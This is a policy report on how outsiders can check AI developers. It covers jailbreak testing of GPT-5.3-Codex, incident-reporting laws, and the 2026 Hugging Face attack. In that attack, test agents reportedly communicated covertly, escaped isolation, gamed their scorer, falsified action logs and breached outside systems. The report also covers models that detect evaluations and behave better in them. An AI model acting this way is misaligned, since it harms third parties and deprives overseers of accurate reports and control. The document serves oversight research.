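Government institutes can get access that ordinary researchers can't. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both tested GPT-5.3-Codex before its release. OpenAI gave UK AISI a version with the monitor switched on, so that it could test the safeguards as well as the model.

UK AISI's testers spent about ten hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards for many forbidden requests. They found one that needed a single message. According to OpenAI, it achieved "0.778 pass@200" on forbidden hacking requests that the company had supplied, meaning that for about 78% of the requests, at least one of 200 attempts worked.

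Single attempts may have succeeded far less often. If every attempt had the same chance *p* of success, then 1 − (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰ = 0.778, which gives *p* ≈ 0.75%. This is the lowest possible average success rate, and the average would be higher if some requests were easier than others. A tester who tried each request only once might therefore have concluded that the safeguards worked more than 99% of the time, even though an attacker who tried 200 times would usually have succeeded.

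This is a useful check on OpenAI's claim, in the system card, that it had sufficiently reduced the risk from undiscovered universal jailbreaks. OpenAI's main reasons were that these jailbreaks would be hard to find, that its monitoring could still catch anyone who used one, and that it could respond quickly to any that became public. Ten hours of expert work may be an obstacle for an amateur, but probably not for a criminal group with money. The retries might expose an attacker, though, because OpenAI also monitors suspicious accounts. The test does not seem to have covered that defence.

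The people OpenAI hired needed more time, spending 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks and finding six complete ones. They spent another 2,151 hours looking for individual requests that the monitor wrongly let through, and found 132. OpenAI observed that more skilled groups succeeded faster, while less skilled groups sometimes found nothing. A report that testers found no jailbreak therefore means little unless readers know how skilled the testers were. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing these numbers, though readers can't tell whether it left out anything worse.

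CAISI tested the model's hacking ability and used it to find new bugs in real software. The system card gives no scores from these tests. It says the model kept making progress after tens of hours of analysis and that CAISI would disclose the bugs responsibly. CAISI may have good reasons to keep the details confidential, but outsiders can't compare a summary like this with OpenAI's own scores.

In this case the public learned of both institutes' results from the developer whose model they had tested. The institutes have sometimes published their own reports, including joint ones in late 2024 on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek had released the weights, so CAISI could run the models on its own computers without asking for access. Outsiders can check models with released weights more thoroughly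 than any others, and can keep a copy in case the developer later changes the model.

Governments may be the only outsiders able to test properly for some dangers. OpenAI notes that nobody can fully study the development of nuclear weapons outside a classified setting. A university researcher checking whether a model could help build a nuclear weapon would not be allowed to know the right answers.

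### The Midas Project compares OpenAI with its promises

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 after comparing the company's safety frameworks with what the company published about each new model. It did not need access to any model to do this.

The watchdog's first complaint, in February 2026, said that GPT-5.3-Codex was missing safeguards. Whether they were required depended on wording that OpenAI itself called ambiguous. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only if a model with high hacking ability could also work independently for a long time ("long-range autonomy"). It said that tests and the judgement of its own experts had shown no long-range autonomy. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company as "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

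But OpenAI had no definitive test for this ability and relied on substitutes. The Midas Project argued that the company therefore couldn't show that the model lacked the ability, especially since a weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the framework's wording did not look ambiguous to him.

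The system card gives the critics some support. OpenAI rated the model "high" for cybersecurity because it could not rule out dangerous hacking abilities, but it treated the lack of evidence for long-range autonomy as a reason not to require the safeguards. CAISI's observation that the model kept making progress for tens of hours also seems relevant, but it isn't conclusive because CAISI's experts may have been guiding the model.

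Nolan reported that the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. In July, after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had complied with the same safeguard.

The group's second complaint, in September, concerned a newer document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI had published in May to comply with SB 53 and European rules. The framework covers four categories of risk: hacking, biological and other weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It describes three tiers of increasing danger for most of these. The Midas Project looked for the tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, and found none. The group alleged at least three violations of SB 53, according to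 Forlini.

OpenAI denied this and again said it was "confident" that it complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, and had given Astra that framework's highest rating for cybersecurity risk. It said the newer document explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements. But the Midas Project says the older framework doesn't assess loss of control, a danger that the Hugging Face attack had just made much harder to dismiss.

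Who is right depends partly on the newer framework, which is worded more loosely than the complaint suggests. OpenAI wrote that it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It set no tiers for manipulation and described most of its tiers for loss of control as exploratory. It also wrote that it reviews each category's tiers before accepting a risk, and that it publishes "details of these assessments" when it launches a model. OpenAI could argue that it never promised to publish the tiers themselves.

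This defence seems weakest for loss of control. OpenAI wrote that it already estimates how likely and how severe that risk is, so readers could reasonably expect to see something about it. SB 53 also requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, whatever they promise in their frameworks. OpenAI might reply that its older framework covers AI self-improvement, which the newer one lists as a possible cause of loss of control, but self-improvement would cover only part of the category.

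The Midas Project can't tell from outside whether OpenAI did the missing assessments. If OpenAI never did them, it may have made a false statement about following its framework. If it did them, it may have disliked the results and concealed a danger, or it may have believed in good faith that it had no duty to publish the tiers. Somebody would have to read OpenAI's internal records to find out which of these happened. Even at SB 53's maximum penalty, three violations would cost OpenAI only $3 million.

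A court may not decide the question soon. In the November suit against OpenAI, the California Attorney General alleges that the company failed to follow its own internal policies, but the caption of the complaint does not cite SB 53.

This kind of check also depends on how specific the companies' promises are. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria, drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The frameworks left out or under-specified many aspects. The Midas Project's method therefore puts companies that make specific promises at the greatest disadvantage. Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring every framework to cover the same minimum list of subjects.

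### Access terms and safe harbours

A researcher testing safeguards has to behave much like an attacker. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI tracks suspicious requests from each account and may warn, restrict or ban the user. A researcher who sent a forbidden request 200 times, as UK AISI's testers did, could lose her account before she had enough data. OpenAI may also send risky requests to a less capable model, so she would need to check which model she was testing.

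Security professionals can verify their identity and join an OpenAI programme that gives them more access. OpenAI lists red teaming, or simulated attacks, among its accepted uses, but members who frequently ask for harmful actions can lose access. The programme may suit someone using the model to test a client's network, but it is less suitable for someone trying to show that OpenAI's safeguards don't work, because OpenAI decides who may join and stay.

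A banned researcher might open another account under a different name, but this could breach her contract with the company and perhaps violate computer-crime law. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to use the main federal hacking statute to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy covers people who look for security flaws, so it may not protect someone who studies whether a model gives dangerous medical or biological advice. It also doesn't stop a company from suing the researcher.

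In 2024, Shayne Longpre and other AI researchers proposed that developers offer two safe harbours, or promises not to penalise good-faith research. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from lawsuits, and a technical one would protect their accounts from suspension. Researchers probably need both, because they can't log in if their accounts are suspended and may be afraid to publish if they could be sued.

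Brundage and colleagues recommend that policymakers and developers create "targeted" safe harbours, which would protect researchers and auditors only if they followed established good practice. They also want someone to remain liable when research causes harm. For example, a researcher who posted a working jailbreak for nerve-agent instructions without giving the company time to fix it should not escape responsibility by calling it research.

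It is hard to write conditions that a developer can't use against its critics. Requiring researchers to report a dangerous flaw to the company first is reasonable, but the company shouldn't be able to delay publication forever. Software security researchers often set a deadline, commonly 90 days, after which they publish whether or not the company has fixed the flaw. A similar deadline could work for jailbreaks, perhaps with the most dangerous details left out of the published version. Someone other than the developer should also settle disputes over whether a researcher acted in good faith, since a company that has misled the public has an incentive to call the researcher who caught it a hacker.

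Even a generous safe harbour would protect only research on what outsiders can already access. Brundage and colleagues note that most outside assessments rely on public information and public products, from which outsiders can seldom tell whether a company softened or withheld a bad result. A researcher with full legal protection could send a released model 300,000 requests and publish every answer, but she couldn't test the version the developer uses internally.

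## Does incident reporting reveal what developers do not volunteer?

The model that did most of the damage in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so ordinary researchers could not test it. Incident reporting laws could cover such cases, because they require a developer to tell an authority when something has gone badly wrong, even inside the company. But these laws define incidents narrowly. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), none of the year's known cases of AI agents breaking out of their test environments clearly met the definition that American states use.

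### What must developers report, and when?

The incident-reporting requirements in California's SB 53 already apply, and those in New York's RAISE Act take effect at the start of 2027. The European Union has one set of reporting rules for the most advanced general-purpose models and another for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice also accept fixed deadlines for reporting incidents.

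| Rules | What counts | Deadline | Applies from | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| RAISE Act | Essentially the same | 72 hours; also 24 hours to the police or a similar authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2027 | DIGIT, an office in New York's Department of Financial Services |
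| AI Act, most advanced general-purpose models | Serious incidents, such as a death, serious harm to property or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Without undue delay | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | The AI Office |
| Code of Practice | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | August 2025 | The AI Office |
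| AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | December 2027 or August 2028, after a postponement | National authorities |

Illinois will also have a 72-hour deadline from the beginning of 2027. When a deadline starts to run can matter as much as how long it is. California's 15 days run from the discovery of an incident. New York's 72 hours can also start when the company learns facts that give it good reason to believe an incident occurred, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). This makes leaving a worrying log uninvestigated riskier for a company in New York than for one in California.

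The public will see little of what developers report. CalMatters explains that nobody can obtain Californian incident reports through a public records request. The Office of Emergency Services may share them with legislators and the governor, possibly after removing trade secrets. From 2027 it will publish an annual summary that does not name the companies or models. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, points out that developers in Europe report to the AI Office and have no duty to share the lessons routinely with the rest of the industry.

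No US federal law clearly requires AI developers to report incidents. The White House's Super Intelligence Force announced in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a process. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) notes that the practices federal agencies published around the same time are voluntary. A Stanford group that tracks transparency found that only three of 13 AI companies regularly reported incidents on their own, according to CalMatters.

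### Who knew about the 2026 incidents, and when?

In each of these cases, AI agents got into systems that belonged to somebody else.

| Event | Who noticed first | When the developer knew | When it told the victim or an authority | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July, after warning signs from May | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face; 21 July that OpenAI's models were responsible |
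| An OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal, June | Apparently OpenAI | August | Mid-September | About 23 September |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations in tests dating back to April | Apparently Anthropic | Apparently July | Unclear | 30 July |
| Google's Gemini hacks three companies during an outside laboratory's test | Unclear | Nearly two months before the public | Unclear | When *The Wall Street Journal* asked Google for comment |
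| A Meta model breaks out of a test | Apparently Meta | Unclear | Unclear | Within days of Anthropic's disclosure or OpenAI's |

The delay in discovering an incident is separate from the delay in reporting it. OpenAI took a week to realise that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, but then told Hugging Face the same day. In the Australian case, discovery took about two months and reporting took another month. A reporting deadline can shorten only the reporting delay, unless the law also requires companies to look for incidents.

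OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack shows that a company can have much of the evidence without understanding it. On 26 May, an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for one another on a server and getting onto the internet when they should not have. A security alert on 27 June led staff to a hacking test called ExploitGym, but they advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the server had failed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, fixed several weaknesses and told the software's maker. It resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

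Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had caught an attack by an autonomous AI agent. It had told law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI got in touch, as a customer worried about its own data. The two companies did not realise that they were probably investigating the same attack until 20 July, when they compared stolen credentials.

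This looks much more like ignorance than concealment, since a company hiding its part in a break-in would have little reason to start comparing credentials with the victim. What OpenAI knew before the attack is less clear. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders did not know about the agents' message board in early July, or did not grasp its significance, although other employees had seen it in May.

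In the Australian case, OpenAI knew about the incident but waited to report it. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, relaying a report in *The Guardian*, says the agent had reached data from Services Australia and three other systems. Fischer and Presta add that OpenAI reported this by email to a general public inbox. It later apologised and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its own investigation. Australia's prime minister described the privacy consequences as minor, but for a month the people who ran those systems had no reason to check what else the agent had done.

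Anthropic's models have also acted on real systems by mistake. Hoefer describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. Anthropic itself reported this to the government. In November, Platkin LLP and other lawyers filed *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* for four advocacy groups. It lists several more incidents, including a false report to the Philadelphia police. Much of that list comes from the press.

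None of these delays proves deception. A developer may need weeks to find out what its agents did, and an early report may be wrong. Google's silence is the hardest to excuse, but not telling the public is different from lying to a regulator, and Google may have told the three companies privately.

### Did the law require a report?

SB 53 requires developers to report incidents that fall into any of four categories of critical safety incident, which LawAI sets out. The categories seem to apply to the two best-documented cases as follows.

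| Category | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody accesses, alters or steals a model's weights, leading to death, injury or loss of property | Agents took credentials, code and data, but OpenAI does not mention weights | No sign of this |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk (over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage) | An autonomous cyberattack, but with far less damage | Minor consequences |
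| Loss of control of a model, causing death or injury | Loss of control, but no injuries | Loss of control, but no injuries |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable | No public evidence of this |

The fourth category excludes deception that an evaluation was designed to elicit. OpenAI designed ExploitGym's test environment to measure hacking ability, and did not ask the agents to leave that environment or falsify anything. But the outside investigators found that agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete the records of their actions. In about 7% of the records they reviewed, an agent had made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another.

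OpenAI could argue that these were small experiments by agents trying to pass a test, and that they did not make a catastrophe materially more likely. The opposite argument is also reasonable, because the same agents were breaking into a real company without human direction. Californian officials decided that the incident did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The Medicare case is more clearly outside the law's scope.

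Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that the governor should have signed his earlier bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024. That bill would have required a report within 72 hours of certain events, such as a model acting on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of serious harm. The Hugging Face attack would probably have met this test more easily, because nobody would have had to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI.

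European law may have covered the attack, but this is also open to dispute. Fischer and Presta doubt that the attack meets the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, because nobody died, no critical infrastructure failed and no property was seriously harmed. They cite an article in *Lawfare* for this, but the article's summary takes the opposite view. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch and Bastians (2026) consider the attack reportable but worry that future incidents may not be. The European Commission has advised, in non-binding guidance, that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office anyway, but the Office found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

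### OpenAI's proposal to widen SB 53

On 21 August, OpenAI called for California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported that it also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development. Constantin (2026) described OpenAI as the first major AI developer to seek changes to the law in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

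This would be an improvement, because a developer that monitors its tests is more likely to notice an incident before the victim does. But OpenAI's published wording calls for monitoring and does not mention a new duty to report the incidents that developers find. A legislator who adopted it would need to add that duty, or developers could discover more incidents and still keep them private.

The definition is also narrower than it looks, because an incident must meet both parts. It fits the Hugging Face attack well, but it might not cover the Medicare case, depending on whether the agent could have reached anything confidential. It would probably not cover the visa applications, since anyone can submit that form. Damage to the developer's own systems, such as the compromised server on 5 July, would count only if it could also have led to an attack on somebody else.

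Constantin and Engadget both present the proposal as a reversal. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* more carefully calls it a change of emphasis, because OpenAI's August 2025 letter to the governor warned about the cost of fragmented state rules but did not name SB 53. California does not appear to have amended the law by early December 2026. The proposal came ten days before the legislature's session ended, which left very little time to pass anything.

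### What did METR and Redwood add?

The outside investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, wrote a 91-page report, while OpenAI wrote 37 pages, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI explained in detail how the agents got into Hugging Face, but the investigators gave a better account of how many agents took part and why.

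According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks because the software they had to break into could not be exploited in the way the test required. They looked for ways to cheat and soon worked out how to generate the secret codes that served as proof of success.

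The agents did not use these codes, because they wrongly believed that OpenAI's automated scorer would read their records and reject a code obtained by cheating. So they attacked Hugging Face in search of clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI had described agents that thought Hugging Face might host solutions to their tasks, but METR concluded that the agents mostly wanted to understand the scorer rather than steal answers. Hiding the answers more carefully would therefore not have removed their main reason for the attack.

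The investigators also made some progress on incomplete evidence. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, the records of what individual agents thought and did, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators noted that this set was incomplete, OpenAI provided a broader one of 1,196. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random from the agents' message board, tried to find the transcript in which each was written, and estimated that the agents in their collection had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. PIP's auditors could have used a similar check on the company's gel purchases.

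However, OpenAI supplied both sets of records and defined the scope of the investigation. The investigators agreed to answer seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The scope excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked, the earlier incidents in training, and the agents' later takeover of OpenAI's systems. The investigators could not run the prototype that led the attack. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, though they said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

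The AI agents that helped with the analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR noticed no lies in that analysis but was not confident that it would have detected them. METR also acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its conclusions.

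The investigation tested OpenAI's account of what the agents did, but not of what its employees knew. METR had already published a list of what a full investigation would need, including the ability to run every model involved and to search the training data for similar incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. But that list is mainly about the models. To find deception by OpenAI, investigators would also have to read the messages its staff exchanged after the alerts in May and June.

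### The dragging that Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but still hit her. It stopped, then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise had to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety. Its first reports described the collision but left out the dragging, although employees had already seen it on video. Cruise also met several regulators the next day. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that employees at these meetings had played the video without explaining what it showed. A poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing all of it, and nobody from Cruise told them what they had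 missed.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which had issued Cruise's permits, said it learned of the dragging from another government agency. It received the full video on 13 October and suspended the permits on 24 October. Cruise disputed the department's claim that the company had shown only part of the video at the first meeting.

The fines came later and were small for a company of this size:

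- California's Public Utilities Commission fined Cruise $112,500.
- NHTSA imposed a penalty of $1.5 million for the incomplete reports.
- Cruise paid a criminal fine of $500,000 and admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation.

Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more. Its chief executive resigned within weeks, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

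Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and did not find that employees had set out to deceive anyone. But some employees knew about the dragging, and the written reports omitted it. This resembles the developer that publishes only seven of its ten test runs. Although the duty to report did not make Cruise candid, it produced a document that officials could compare with the video and that prosecutors could call false.

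An AI developer's report would be harder to check in this way. Officials could see the whole crash in a short video, but the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack were too long for anyone to read in full, and only OpenAI had them. GovAI therefore recommends specifying which data developers must preserve. A regulator would still have to ask for the data and know how to read it.

### Why would a company report its own deception?

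Self-reporting works best for events that a company does not much mind disclosing or expects others to discover anyway. A company that has hidden three bad test runs will not file a report about them. The reporting company also makes the first decision about whether an event meets the definition of an incident, and it writes the description. If an employee decides that a strange alert is harmless, the regulator may never receive a report to question.

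The penalties for not reporting probably won't change this by themselves. Suppose that disclosing an incident would cost a company *D* in lost business, and that there is a chance *q* of exposure if it stays silent. If somebody exposes it, it loses *D* anyway, plus an extra cost *F* in fines and lost trust. A company that cares only about money will report if

*D* < *q* × (*D* + *F*), or equivalently *F* > *D* × (1 − *q*) ÷ *q*

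If, for illustration, the cost were $50 million and the chance of exposure were 10%, *F* would have to be more than $450 million. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and New York's is $3 million for repeat violations. If the chance of exposure rose to 50%, *F* would only have to exceed $50 million, and a scandal alone might cost a large company that much. So giving other people ways to reveal an incident may be more useful than raising the fine.

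Employees and victims might reveal what a developer does not. A Californian employee may tell the state about an incident that she reasonably believes her company failed to report. Hugging Face, a victim, detected the attack before OpenAI knew about it and had its own logs. If the two companies had given a regulator conflicting accounts, the regulator could have compared them.

Victims often don't know whom to blame, though. Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent had attacked it, but not whose agent it was. GovAI recommends more reliable ways of tracing agents to their developers, so that victims can complain to the right company and to the authority that oversees it. Some victims don't notice the attack. The Australian government seems to have learned of the June intrusion only when OpenAI reported it three months later.

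Suppliers may see things that neither the developer's regulator nor the victim can. OpenAI told JFrog, the maker of the compromised server software, about one of the weaknesses on 6 July, five days before the attack on Hugging Face began. JFrog may have had no reason to think this was more than an ordinary bug report. But a cloud company or software supplier that receives several such reports from one developer might notice a pattern, and could report it to an authority if it had a simple way to do so.

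In California and New York, members of the public may report incidents too. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that independent reporting is urgently needed beyond the largest developers. Hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents were in circulation by early 2026. Researchers at the University of Toronto have shown that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. A developer usually can't report what happens when other people run its model on their own computers, because it never sees the logs.

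The law could also cover near misses, as GovAI recommends, and incidents during training or internal use. OpenAI discovered on 5 July that agents had taken control of its server. If that had counted as a near miss, a 72-hour deadline would have required a report by 8 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face. A 15-day deadline would have let OpenAI wait until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. With the earlier report, a regulator might not have acted before the attack, but it could have asked why the tests had resumed.

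Companies will be reluctant to report near misses if each report invites a lawsuit. GovAI suggests testing safe harbours for developers that report early and candidly. Australia's review of the Medicare incident also recommended exploring protections for people who report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities. But the government's plan for new AI laws, announced the same day, did not address limits on how officials may use the reported information, according to an article by the Australian law firm Piper Alderman, *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

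American pilots who unintentionally break a rule can usually avoid a penalty if they report it within ten days to a NASA programme, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents. A similar programme for AI should protect a developer that reports an honest failure quickly, but not one that leaves out facts it knows. Cruise reported its crash promptly, so protection that depended only on speed would have covered the company even though its report omitted that the car had dragged a pedestrian.

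## What can monitoring after release show that tests cannot?

Once a product is on sale, its maker has much less control over who tests it and how. Since the Volkswagen scandal, the European Union has taken advantage of this by testing cars on the road and continuing to test them after they go on sale. AI models may need similar checks, because many can detect tests and some seem to behave better as a result.

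### How Europe tests cars now

In 2017, the EU adopted a tougher laboratory test and added a road test, according to the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service. In the road test, someone drives the car while a portable instrument measures its exhaust, much as in the West Virginia researchers' tests of Volkswagens. Software that cleans up the exhaust only in a laboratory should therefore no longer be enough to get a car approved.

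A second reform, which has applied since September 2020, covers cars already on the market. Regulation 2018/858 (European Union, 2024, consolidated text) requires each country to test at least one vehicle a year for every 40,000 new ones registered the year before, with a minimum of five tests. At least 20% of these tests must cover emissions and include real driving conditions, according to the Council of the EU's *Approval and market surveillance for cars*. A country with two million new registrations would have to do at least 50 tests, at least ten of them on emissions.

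The Commission also tests cars itself. It can select vehicles from a manufacturer's production, or borrow registered cars with the owners' consent. It may not hire the laboratory that did the original approval test. Manufacturers must hand over every setting needed to repeat that test, and national authorities can demand access to software and algorithms. The Commission must publish its findings and name the manufacturer. It can order recalls across the EU and impose fines of up to €30,000 per car, according to European Energy Innovation's *New rules on cleaner and safer cars now apply across Europe*.

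These checks have found few violations. In Sweden, the authority that approves cars must also test some of them in use, in the laboratory and on the road. *In-Service Conformity Report 2025* (Lindell, 2026) reports that the authority tested 79 cars in 2025 and two failed. One was a Kia with such unusual nitrogen oxide emissions that the authority was still investigating. All five groups of Volkswagens passed.

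The Commission's own results were similar. The Joint Research Centre's *European Market Surveillance of Pollutant Emissions from Internal Combustion Engine Vehicles* (2024) reported that no car failed the standard laboratory or road tests in 2023, though one failed a durability test. Some petrol cars emitted a lot of carbon monoxide when the engine was working hard, and one diesel emitted relatively high levels of nitrogen oxides at high altitude. Strategies in the cars' software caused these emissions, but national authorities had checked the strategies and approved them in principle.

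Manufacturers may have become more honest because they expect these tests, but the results can't show how many would otherwise have cheated. The Swedish authority also chooses which cars to test partly by using sales and warranty data from the manufacturers. The rules let independent laboratories test cars too, but none did in Sweden in 2025.

High emissions are not deception if an authority has approved them, even if they surprise the public. The ICCT, which had commissioned the West Virginia study, found that many manufacturers in Europe had weakened emission controls during road driving and justified this by saying it protected the engine. Authorities did little about it.

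### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to recognise laboratory tests, but AI models can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. This ability, called evaluation awareness, is easiest to observe when a model mentions in its written reasoning that it might be in a test. Researchers usually have another model grade such remarks. For example, *Value Leakage* (2026) gives a higher score to "this is likely a test" than to "this might be a test".

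Such remarks have become common in some tests. Apollo found them in up to a third of its runs when it tested whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet would scheme against its developers. Anthropic reported that they rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites both figures in its review of earlier work. But a model may recognise a test without writing this down, so counting remarks gives only a lower bound on how often models recognise tests.

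Li and colleagues therefore asked models directly whether a transcript came from a test. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, including ordinary chats and long programming sessions. A model answered up to five questions about each transcript. The researchers chose the questions that worked best for each model and scored each transcript by the share of answers indicating a test.

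They summarised the results with AUROC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition would give 1. The 12 models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best. In a 2025 study that they built on, AUROCs reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 for tasks in which the model acts as an agent.

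These results show that models can recognise tests when asked to, but not that they do so unprompted or change their behaviour in response. The transcripts also came from public sources and may not resemble any one company's traffic. The results also depended on which model wrote the transcript, as every model tended to rate Claude's conversations as more like real use than those of competing models.

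Experiments that alter a model's awareness of being tested provide better evidence about behaviour. Several groups have identified signals inside models that correspond to recognising a test, and found that strengthening or weakening these signals changed how safely the models behaved. Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo, reported in his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) that models did more covert harm when researchers removed this awareness and less when they added it. He also said that awareness had reached 20.6% in an experimental model, and that some models searched for files such as "grader.py" to find out how they would be scored.

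A truthful test report can then be quite misleading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model helps with 1% of harmful requests when it thinks it is in a test and 10% when it doesn't. If it recognises 90% of the developer's tests, the developer will measure a rate of

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%

If the model mistakes only 10% of real conversations for tests, the rate in use will be

0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 10% = 9.1%

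The developer could publish every result and still understate the danger almost fivefold. Tests can also overstate the danger, since a model may behave badly when it detects that its actions have no real consequences.

An AI developer could also build a defeat device, such as a filter that recognises known test questions and blocks the answers. From the outside, this might look exactly like evaluation awareness. An investigator would need the company's code and messages to tell the two apart.

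Apollo Research (2026) argued in May that this is why evaluators need deeper access, including to the model's internal workings. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* recommends keeping models' reasoning readable and strengthening safeguards after release. Such safeguards would help even if nobody worked out why a model had behaved better in its tests than after release.

### Who can see how a model behaves in use?

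The developer's usage logs usually contain the fullest evidence. They can show how often the model refused, how often a filter blocked an answer and which version was running. The developer can also turn real conversations into tests by removing the last answer and having a new model write another. If a company calls misuse rare while its filters block thousands of requests a day for help with weapons, its logs could expose the contradiction. But the developer decides who reads the logs and, unless a law specifies it, how long to keep them, so an employee or an authority would usually have to reveal such a contradiction.

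A tester who buys access anonymously controls the evidence. She opens an ordinary account, pays the ordinary price, sends her requests and keeps the answers. She could catch a developer that gives evaluators a safer model than its customers receive, or that quietly removes a safeguard it still advertises. But her requests must also look ordinary. The leading models in the study by Li and colleagues identified many standard benchmarks as tests, so a model might still identify those questions as a test even if the anonymous account hid her identity from the company.

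Business customers have different evidence. A bank that uses a model to answer its customers may keep its own logs, and would probably notice if the model started inventing account balances. The logs could show that the developer had changed the model after promising not to, or had exaggerated its reliability. However, the bank sees only its own use of the model, and may prefer a discount to a public dispute. An authority could still use complaints from such customers to decide what to test, much as the Swedish car authority uses warranty claims.

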